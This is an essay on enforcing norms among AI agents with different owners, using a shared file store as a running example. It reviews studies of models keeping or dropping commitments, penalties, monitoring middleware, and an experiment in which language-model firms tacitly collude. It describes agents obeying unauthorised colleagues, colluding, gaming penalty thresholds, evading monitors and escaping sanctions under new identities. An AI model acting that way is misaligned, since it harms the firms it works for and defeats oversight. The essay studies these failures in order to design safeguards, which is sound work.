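If A, B and C all run on language models, the designers could put their original sentence in each agent's instructions, since language models can read it.

There is a good case for doing so, because a model can consider what "need" means in the circumstances and tell an agent in the middle of a long write from one that has failed to release its lock. It can also apply the norm to situations that nobody foresaw. Designers also avoid the difficult work of translating the norm into formal rules. Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that eFLINT is not yet easy enough for legal experts without software training to use, and that turning a legal text into working rules takes both legal and software expertise.

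The first objection is that the three designers understood the sentence differently. Models from different companies may do the same, and a single model may change its interpretation when the wording or the situation changes. C might also decide that it needs the file whenever releasing it would be inconvenient. Nobody can prove in advance that a model will comply, whereas Christie and colleagues can prove this for messages that pass through Kiko's adapter. And anything the agent reads later can weaken the effect of a norm in its instructions.

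Wei and colleagues measured how well models follow one stated norm. In their test, an assistant in a company chatroom promises a team member, say Alice, that it will do something once a condition holds, such as book a room when the agenda is final. Later, a cancellation comes from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Under the creditor rule, the assistant should accept a cancellation only from Alice or the colleague she named.

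In half of the episodes, the assistant also had an explicit policy. Under this policy, only the requester or someone they name may cancel, managers have no such authority by default, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. The table compares results without and with the policy, over 1,080 episodes per model.

| Model | Acts despite a valid cancellation | Drops the promise on an invalid one without checking | Handles the case fully correctly |
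| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% | 32% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% | 36% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% | 25% → 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% | 35% → 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% | 29% → 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 50% → 81% |

Stating the norm in a policy helped every model overall, and helped Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol most. Without the policy, these two dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, after a colleague cancelled it directly. Nobody had told them who could cancel, so this was not entirely a failure to follow a norm. With the policy, they usually asked Alice first.

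The policy was much less effective at stopping models from acting after a valid cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge that Alice no longer wanted the room, then book it a few turns later when the agenda was ready. It appears to have lost track of the cancellation, and a clearer rule doesn't fix that. GPT-6 Luna made this mistake more than twice as often with the policy, perhaps because the policy made it more reluctant to drop any promise.

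The models also tended to obey whoever had spoken last. In some episodes, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. Without the policy, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in 67% to 100% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. With the policy, Gemma still did so in 94% of runs. An agent on a shared network will receive many such messages from agents that have no authority over its commitments.

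Wei and colleagues then gave the models different pieces of missing information. One sentence explaining that a promise belongs to the person who received it cut invalid cancellations from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B, but hardly changed GPT-6 Luna's results. Among the four models compared, only a record of whether the promise was still owed reduced the opposite error, acting after a valid cancellation.

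The most practical remedy was a ledger in which the assistant recorded its own commitments and their status. This eliminated the second error in four of five models. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases fully correctly with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% when it had only the policy. A ledger might also have helped Mira, the agent that announced a new policy on suspicious requests but left no lasting record of it.

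The test covered only six kinds of task, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's 81% runs from 63% to 92%. In one task, the request omitted the text that the assistant had to post, and some models sensibly asked for it but were scored as dropping the promise. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged some of the messages, including its own, and agreed only moderately well with a human about whether an assistant had properly notified the requester. Five of the models ran without extended reasoning and the sixth with little. More reasoning might have changed the results, since Wei and colleagues found that it shifted smaller models towards the behaviour of larger ones. Finally, whether Alice or her manager may cancel a booking is a clearer question than how long an agent needs a file, so the results may not hold for vaguer norms.

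Some evidence also suggests that commitment records help groups of agents. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) had agents record each piece of work they delegated, including its terms, its deadline and the evidence that would show it was complete. The software checked every action against the record, so an agent couldn't start work on a request before both sides had agreed to it. An agent that delegated work also remained responsible for its own earlier commitment. For example, B would still owe A the clean table it had promised, even if C failed to keep its promise to B to free the file.

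Nguyen and colleagues report gains over other methods of up to 18.7 points in task performance and 10.2 points in a responsibility score. The responsibility score averages four measures, including task completion, so the two gains partly overlap. The agents worked towards a shared mission and might keep less honest records if their principals disagreed.

For the lock, the designers could put the original sentence in each agent's instructions and have the store record who had asked for which file and when the answer was due. C would read that record before each action and would have to use its own judgement only about whether it still needed the file.

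## Enforcing norms on a network

Agent C may read the norm, see A's request in the store's record and still keep the file. Enforcement covers every means of getting C to comply. *Regimentation* designs the system so that a breach is impossible. *Sanctioning* leaves a breach possible, but detects it and imposes a consequence. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as closing some of the paths a system could otherwise take, which reduces the agents' autonomy, while sanctioning only discourages agents from taking them.

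### Blocking a breach or punishing it

The store can regiment the norm about holding files by issuing locks that expire after ten minutes. This requires control of the store's software and a rule simple enough to enforce with a clock. It also requires a safeguard against slow processes. If C's process stalls for eleven minutes and then resumes, it may keep writing to a file that A has since locked. The store can prevent this by numbering its locks and rejecting any write that carries an old number.

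To sanction a breach of the same norm, the network needs a log, a judge and a penalty. The log records when A asked for the file and when C released it. The judge, which may be a program, checks whether more than ten minutes passed. The penalty might be that C gets no new locks for an hour. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues add repairs, the actions that put the system right after a breach. Here the repair is to delete C's lock and tell A that the file is open, which A needs much more than it needs C's punishment.

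*Governing Governance* (2017) names two drawbacks of regimentation. Someone has to be able to build the barrier, and the barrier does not allow for exceptions, such as a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. C's fifteen-minute write is such a case, because a lock that expires after ten minutes leaves the table half-written. The first drawback matters for norms about information, because once B has read A's table to clean it, no setting in the store can stop B's firm from using the customers' addresses elsewhere.

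Sanctioning allows exceptions, since C can finish its write and then accept the penalty or explain itself. But sanctions come after the harm. If C's lock makes A's report late, suspending C will not produce the report. Sanctions therefore protect poorly against harm that nobody can undo or compensate for.

The store can combine the two. Suppose a lock expires unless the process holding it renews it every ten minutes. A crashed process can't renew, so C's overnight lock would have expired, while an agent in the middle of a long write could keep its lock. A greedy agent could renew all day without writing anything, but the store could detect this from its log and penalise the agent.

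### How large a penalty has to be

A self-interested agent will comply if it expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the breach. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this as a condition on firms that might collude:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding, *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss if it does.

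Suppose agent C gains 10 by holding the file too long, and the network detects one breach in five. If the penalty is *S*, the expected penalty is 0.2 × *S*, so *S* must be above 50 to deter C. With a penalty of 40, the expected penalty is only 8, and C still gains 2 per breach on average.

In this calculation, C keeps its gain even when the network catches it. If the network also takes the gain back, C keeps the 10 only four times out of five, for an average of 8, and any additional penalty above 40 is enough.

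Judges also make mistakes and sometimes penalize agents that obeyed the norm. If this happens with probability *q*, an agent that obeys loses *qS* on average. Breaking the norm is then worse than obeying it only if the gain from breaking it is less than (*p* − *q*) × *S*. The table applies this to a gain of 10.

| Chance of a penalty after a breach | Chance of a penalty for an honest agent | Penalty must exceed |
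| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 20 |
| 20% | 0% | 50 |
| 1% | 0% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 67 |
| 20% | 15% | 200 |

A network can make up for weak monitoring with harsher penalties, but only if its judge seldom accuses the wrong agent. In the last row, an honest agent expects to lose more than 30 to false accusations, three times what a cheat would gain from one breach. No penalty deters cheating if the judge can't tell honest agents from cheats at all.

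The condition also assumes that the agent weighs gains against losses. C held its lock overnight because it crashed, and a crashed process can't make that comparison. A penalty could still have helped, because C's firm chose the software. If abandoned locks cost the firm money, it has a reason to buy an agent that doesn't leave them behind.

### An agent with nothing to lose

Ghoroghi (2026) points out in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. Barring C from new locks for an hour does not deter it if it has finished work for the day. If C's account holds 20, a fine can take at most 20. When one breach in five is detected, the expected fine is at most 4, so it deters only breaches that gain C less than 4. The threat of a lower standing tomorrow does not deter an agent that its firm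 deletes every evening.

In all these cases the penalty has to fall on the principal. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, cites existing legal support for this. The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an electronic agent as "a tool of the person", and a 2024 United Nations model law takes a similar approach to attributing automated contracts. Liu considers the principle settled and sees evidence as the remaining problem. When several agents contribute to a failure, their owners may agree on the rules but dispute what happened.

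C's firm may object that it didn't write the faulty code. That is a fair complaint against the designer, who is better placed to fix the fault, and the firm can settle it through their contract. But A and B shouldn't have to work out whether the firm or the designer was to blame before anyone compensates them.

The principal may also be hard to find or unable to pay. One answer is to collect money in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that agents put down a deposit, and that the system confiscate all or part of it after a breach. With the numbers above, C's deposit would have to exceed 50, and be larger still if C could break the rule several times before anyone checked. Deposits tie up money that honest firms could use, which burdens small firms more than large ones.

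Fining the principal, here C's firm, affects C's conduct only if the fine has consequences for C. The designer could program C to count its firm's fines as losses, or the firm could replace C after the first fine. Otherwise, an agent built only to finish its job on time will keep the file and leave its firm to pay.

### Middleware that checks every message

Researchers began building enforcement into software well before agents ran on language models. An *electronic institution* is a set of explicit rules for an open group of agents, with software that applies the rules. In *AMELI* (2004), Esteva, Rosell and colleagues described middleware that can run any institution written in their specification language. Agents written in any programming language can join because all messages between them go through the middleware.

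The rules divide activity into scenes. Each scene has roles, limits on how many agents may play each role, and a graph of states in which only certain messages lead from one state to the next. In Esteva and colleagues' example of a market, traders first tell a manager what they want to buy or sell. When enough of them want the same commodity, the manager opens a trading room, which they enter as buyers or sellers. A rule might let buyers accept only the lowest offer after a round of bidding. If a buyer tries to accept a different one, AMELI filters out the message because it matches no permitted step.

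AMELI also keeps a list of the obligations that each agent's messages have created, and removes each one when the agent fulfils it. A scene can also change state after a set time. In the data store, a scene for handing over a file could move to the state "released" ten minutes after A's request, even if C has crashed and sends nothing.

Most of this is regimentation. Aldewereld and colleagues objected that such constraints severely limit agents' autonomy, and proposed an extension that lets agents break some norms. The infrastructure detects and registers each violation, and an enforcing agent is then obliged to respond. In their example, an agent that smokes during a scene loses 50 credits. The institution judges only observable behaviour because it cannot see or control an agent's internal state.

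Some norms cannot be enforced as written. An obligation to pay after Monday, with no later limit, can never be violated, because the agent can always pay later. Aldewereld and colleagues suggest adding a second deadline.

An enforcer may also neglect its duty, and a further rule can detect that. *Governing Governance* describes a similar chain of rules on a railway. A passenger without a ticket should pay a fine, and if the passenger refuses, a guard should throw them off the train. The guard can do this without the passenger's cooperation. An agent on a network can ignore a fine too, so sanctions there probably also need a last step that works without the agent's cooperation, such as a store rejecting all its requests.

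Agents can also enforce norms themselves. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) extends an agent design based on beliefs, desires and intentions so that the agent can reason about norms and sanctions when it decides what to do. If another agent broke a norm, such an agent could refuse it favours for a week. This requires no central judge, but punishing takes the agent's time, and other agents benefit whether or not they join in. Each agent may therefore prefer to leave the punishment to others.

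### A controller beside each agent

Middleware for a whole institution can become a bottleneck if one central component checks everything. In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu set out to enforce rules without central control. They wanted explicit rules that one general mechanism could apply, and a way for a group to adopt a rule without placing any burden on agents outside it.

Their solution gives each agent a controller, a trusted program between the agent and the network. All the controllers carry the same law. Each controller also keeps a record about its agent, called the control state, which the agent can't change directly.

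Minsky and Ungureanu's main example limits the load on a shared database. Each query uses one unit of an agent's budget, and agents can give units to each other. Suppose the operator gives agents A, B and C 100 units each. When A sends a query, its controller checks that A has a unit left, subtracts it and forwards the query. If A needs to send 150 queries, B can give it 50 units. B's controller subtracts them and A's controller adds them. The three agents can never send more than 300 queries in all, yet no controller needs to track the other agents' budgets. An agent that sends every question to ten machines at once uses up its budget ten times as fast.

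The database rule suits this method because each controller can apply it by looking only at its own agent. Controllers can also enforce a rule that only one agent may write to a file at a time, without monitoring every agent, if the right to write is a token that they pass between them. A controller can also act on an obligation when it falls due, so the law could make C's controller pass the token on after ten minutes even if C's process had crashed. This wouldn't work if the controller ran on the same machine as C and the whole machine failed.

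No agent has to send messages under the law. But if the database accepts only messages that come through a controller, an agent that wants data has to accept the budget. This answers part of Burgess's objection that nobody can oblige C. The database's operator can promise to serve only agents that follow the rules, and C can choose whether to use the database.

Minsky and Ungureanu report that their method scales better than a central coordinator and is generally more efficient. The version in this paper deals with inadvertent violations, such as those caused by a bug or ignorance of the law. They treat malicious violations as a separate security problem. The distinction matters on a network with several owners, because a firm that could tamper with its own agent's controller could give itself an unlimited budget.

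### Ostrom's principles and rising penalties

In the systems described so far, a designer writes the rules for the agents. Elinor Ostrom, who helped devise the grammar of rules mentioned earlier, studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation for generations with rules of their own. In 1990 she published eight principles that long-lasting arrangements of this kind tended to share. It is clear who may use the resource. The rules suit local conditions, and the people they bind can help change them. Monitors answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches. Disputes are easy to settle, outside authorities respect the group's right to make rules, and large systems build on smaller groups.

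According to Ghoroghi, Jeremy Pitt and colleagues showed in 2012 that these principles can be written as logical axioms and run in an electronic institution. The principles fit the data store fairly well, because the three firms could vote on how long a lock lasts and appoint a monitor that reports to all of them. But they may not work as well for agents as for villagers, even though a program can follow them. The people in Ostrom's communities lived side by side for decades and could not easily leave or change their names. The firms behind the agents resemble those communities more than the agents do.

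Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested one of these ideas, rising penalties, on language models. In each round, two model-run firms chose how much to make of each of two products. The firms could earn more by tacitly dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. The researchers compared the firms' output with what independent, self-interested firms would produce and graded the difference from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

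The experiment covered 90 markets under each of three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompts included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public results and applied a published sequence of responses: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then suspension from the market. Firms that improved could earn credits to reduce their fines.

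| Regime | Average grade | Severe collusion | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the average grade was worse with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Lower grades are better, and penalties lowered the grade for all six combinations of models.

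They did not prevent all breaches. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 markets. The agents evidently learned from receiving penalties as well as from the announcement of them. Learning through breaches would be a poor way to learn if each breach did lasting harm.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. First, the program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, the same measures that determined the grade. Firms could have spread their output to avoid fines and still held back production to keep prices high. Total profit did fall, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for part of the fall. Second, firms under the third regime received a new notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed. Some of the improvement may come from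 this feedback rather than from the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that two firms in a simple market are a narrow test.

The result is still relevant to the sentence the designers put in C's instructions. Wei and colleagues found that a written policy helped models keep their commitments, but their test never rewarded models for breaking them. When an agent gains from breaking a commitment, such a sentence alone seems much less effective.

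### Five layers for agents with different owners

Chugh and colleagues propose combining several kinds of enforcement in a "social harness", software that handles an agent's dealings with other agents. The first two of its five layers prevent certain failures, the next two help agents detect invalid messages, and the last supports investigation and consequences afterwards.

| Layer | What it does | Use in the data store |
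| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identity | Prevents impersonation by signing each message and tying it to a known principal | A knows that a message about the lock really came from C |
| 2. Ordered communication | Prevents confusion over who said what first | A and B can't each believe that they are next in line |
| 3. Personal firewall | Detects messages that break a format, exceed the sender's authority or apply pressure | B questions A's unverified claim that C's process has died |
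| 4. Shared norms | Detects messages that are out of turn or off the subject | An answer must follow every request for a file |
| 5. Institutions | Investigates with signed records, and can withdraw an agent's access | An investigator compares A's and C's records and suspends C |

The second layer would put messages in order and, where actions are irreversible, have the group agree on the next speaker before that agent's model started work. Otherwise an agent might delete a file or book a room while composing a reply, and dropping the reply wouldn't undo that. The software would also have to guarantee every agent a turn, so that a malicious agent couldn't keep the others silent indefinitely.

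The firewall first checks the form of a message, as an ordinary network filter does. A model in a separate, quarantined context then reads the content and compares it with the principal's policies and the sender's authority. An agent that detects a problem can ignore the message, withdraw from the conversation or report the sender. The quarantined model can't act on a manipulative message, but the message may still mislead it, so this layer is probably the least dependable of the five.

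For valuable tasks, the shared norms would include a formal contract that designers can analyse before anyone uses it. A contract for arranging a meeting, for example, would specify how many people must attend and who may postpone. Designers could check that the meeting will eventually be scheduled even if one participant keeps making excuses. The contract would also define what the firewalls should detect.

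In their scheduling experiments, Chugh and colleagues tested only ordered group messages, which are one part of one layer. They have not tested choosing the speaker in advance or the other four layers. Signatures and access controls are well established in other software, so the first layer could almost certainly be built. No one knows whether the whole stack would make agents from different firms more reliable.

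### Other proposals from 2026

Ghoroghi puts more weight on regimentation. He writes about buildings, where agents for tenants, owners and energy suppliers may give conflicting orders to the same heating system. He proposes that an independent computer model of the building check each command before it reaches the equipment and block any that break the rules. Ghoroghi acknowledges that the model can be wrong, because sensors drift and calculations contain errors. He therefore wants the model's uncertainty to be reported, and blocked commands to be explained and open to appeal. Appeals would partly answer the complaint that regimentation blocks justified exceptions, although there may be no time for one in an emergency.

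Ruan would separate the power to write rules, the power to act and the power to judge, so that no agent assesses its own work. Independent judges would verify a result before the system released it or took any irreversible step. The proposal is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its evidence is a worked design for settling international payments. It comes from a foundation whose digital token would be used for the system's deposits, so the foundation has a financial interest in the proposal.

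Liu focuses on evidence of agreements. Each person's agents share one lasting ledger, and an agreement between two people exists when both ledgers record it. Routine updates need no reply, but both sides must sign any decision that changes a commitment. In the data store, these records would prevent C's firm from later denying that it promised to release the file, and A's firm from inventing the promise.

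| Proposal | When it acts | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chugh and colleagues | Before, during and after a breach | Tests of ordered group messages |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | After a breach, with rising penalties | 90 simulated two-firm markets per regime |
| Ghoroghi | Before a command runs | A research agenda |
| Ruan | Before a result leaves the system, with deposits at stake | A design-level case study |
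| Liu | When parties commit, and later if they disagree | A working system for one person's agents |

These proposals are mostly compatible. The store could use Liu's double signatures to establish what C promised and the escalating penalties to respond if C broke that promise.

### Knowing who an agent is

All of these penalties work only if C can't easily return under another name. C will switch identities whenever it would lose less by switching than by staying suspended, so the penalty can't exceed what C loses by switching. With a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of detection, that loss has to be more than 50, including the price of the new identity and any deposit or good standing C leaves behind.

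A signature proves that a message came from whoever holds a certain key, but not that two keys belong to different owners. One operator can create thousands of keys in a second. In a *Sybil attack*, an operator uses many keys to outvote others or to escape its record of past behaviour. The usual defence is to tie each key to something scarce, such as a registered company or a deposit.

Liu accepts that nothing can stop one person from operating behind several lasting pseudonyms. But he argues that reputation and credentials don't transfer between pseudonyms, so a person who splits their dealings among several has less standing under each one. This should deter someone who wants long-term partners, but it won't deter someone who wants to cheat once and leave.

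Widely used identity standards solve a narrower problem. OAuth, a long-established web standard, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password, and withdraw that access later. Both the Model Context Protocol and A2A can use it. If the store required OAuth, the operator would know which firm's account C was using and could cut off its access. But permission to open a file doesn't show that C's firm authorised C to promise the file to A by noon. Liu criticises both protocols for treating the running agent as the party to a conversation, although the agent may have stopped running by the evening. He proposes signed credentials that state how far an agent may speak for its principal.

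### What monitors miss

Some breaches can't be detected from any one agent's messages. For example, when agents A and B keep passing a file lock to each other, agent C sees only that the file is busy.

The store's log may still reveal it. Suppose the two agents without the file are always waiting, and the store picks the next holder at random. The chance of C missing ten turns in a row would then be about 1 in 1,000. A monitor could find this pattern without reading any messages, just as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program used only public market results. The pattern is a reason to investigate but not proof, since A and B may have had urgent work that day.

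Collusion over information, such as the five separate questions about B's schedule, is harder to find because it leaves nothing in the log of locks. Chugh and colleagues would have each agent keep a signed record of its conversations for an institution to inspect, so that an investigator could notice the five questions together. But the same records contain each firm's private business, and an investigator that can read everyone's records is a tempting target. The firms could limit inspection to cases where someone has complained, which would protect their privacy but would miss schemes whose victims don't know about them.

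The judge may also misread good evidence. Liu tested how a model responds to an incorrect claim from another agent. When the model couldn't verify the claim, it adopted the wrong answer in 54.2% of trials if the claim came first, and in 31.6% if it had already committed to its own answer. When it could verify the claim, it adopted the wrong answer in only 4.2% of trials where the claim came first. Liu reports these results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. The experiment also covered only one model, and the prompts differed in length. If the effect is real, a model that judges disputes about locks should read the log and record its own finding before it hears from A or C, though access to the log would matter more than the order of the arguments.

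### What enforcement costs

Every check takes time. If five agents each need ten seconds to write a message, they finish in ten seconds when they all write at once and in fifty when they take turns. A firewall that calls a model delays every message received. These delays could cancel out much of the speed that makes agents useful, and Chugh and colleagues list them among the things nobody has yet measured.

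Enforcement doesn't have to take the same effort for every action. The network can allow an easily reversed action and check it afterwards. For example, if an agent changes a copy of the table, B can restore the old version. A check beforehand is worth the delay when an action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy or sending customers' addresses to another firm. Expiring locks need only a clock, so they are simple enough to use everywhere.

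Sanctions can also be imposed by mistake, and guarding against this delays them. In the market experiment, the program refused 244 requests for a suspension because the evidence did not yet show a long enough run of coordination. This protected firms from a severe penalty on weak evidence, but it also let some collusion continue. Waiting seems right where a wrongful suspension would stop a firm's work for a day. Where the breach could stop three firms' work, the store might do better to suspend first and hear the appeal within minutes.

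### Who makes the rules

Chugh and colleagues describe how to enforce policies but don't specify who should write them. The operator of a store could, but if it is also one of the three firms, it would write the rules, keep the log and judge disputes involving its own agent. Ruan's separation of powers is a reasonable solution even for firms that don't want to use his token. The three firms could write the rules together, let the operator keep the log and appoint an outsider to judge disputes.

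Firms may agree on general rules more easily than on particular cases. Ghoroghi takes this idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued that people uncertain of their future positions can agree on rules for making later decisions. A firm that doesn't know whether its agent will more often hold a file or wait for one has reason to choose a fair time limit. The argument is weaker if the positions are predictable. If C's jobs always run long, the other firms know that C's firm will want long time limits from the start.

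Rules also need to change. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* describes software that monitors whether agents obey the current norms and whether the system is meeting its objectives, then decides whether to revise the norms. At the store, this monitoring might show that a twelve-minute limit causes fewer half-written tables than a ten-minute one. Somebody still has to choose the objectives, and a system that measures only completed jobs might favour the firm with the most jobs.

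Ghoroghi suggests making some rules harder to change than others. The firms could let the operator adjust the time limit on locks on its own, but require all three to agree before anyone could read another firm's records or raise the maximum penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' system publishes the complete rules before a market opens and computes a digital fingerprint of them, which would change if anyone altered a line. If the store did the same, C's firm could check whether the rule used to suspend its agent was the one in force when the agent took the lock.
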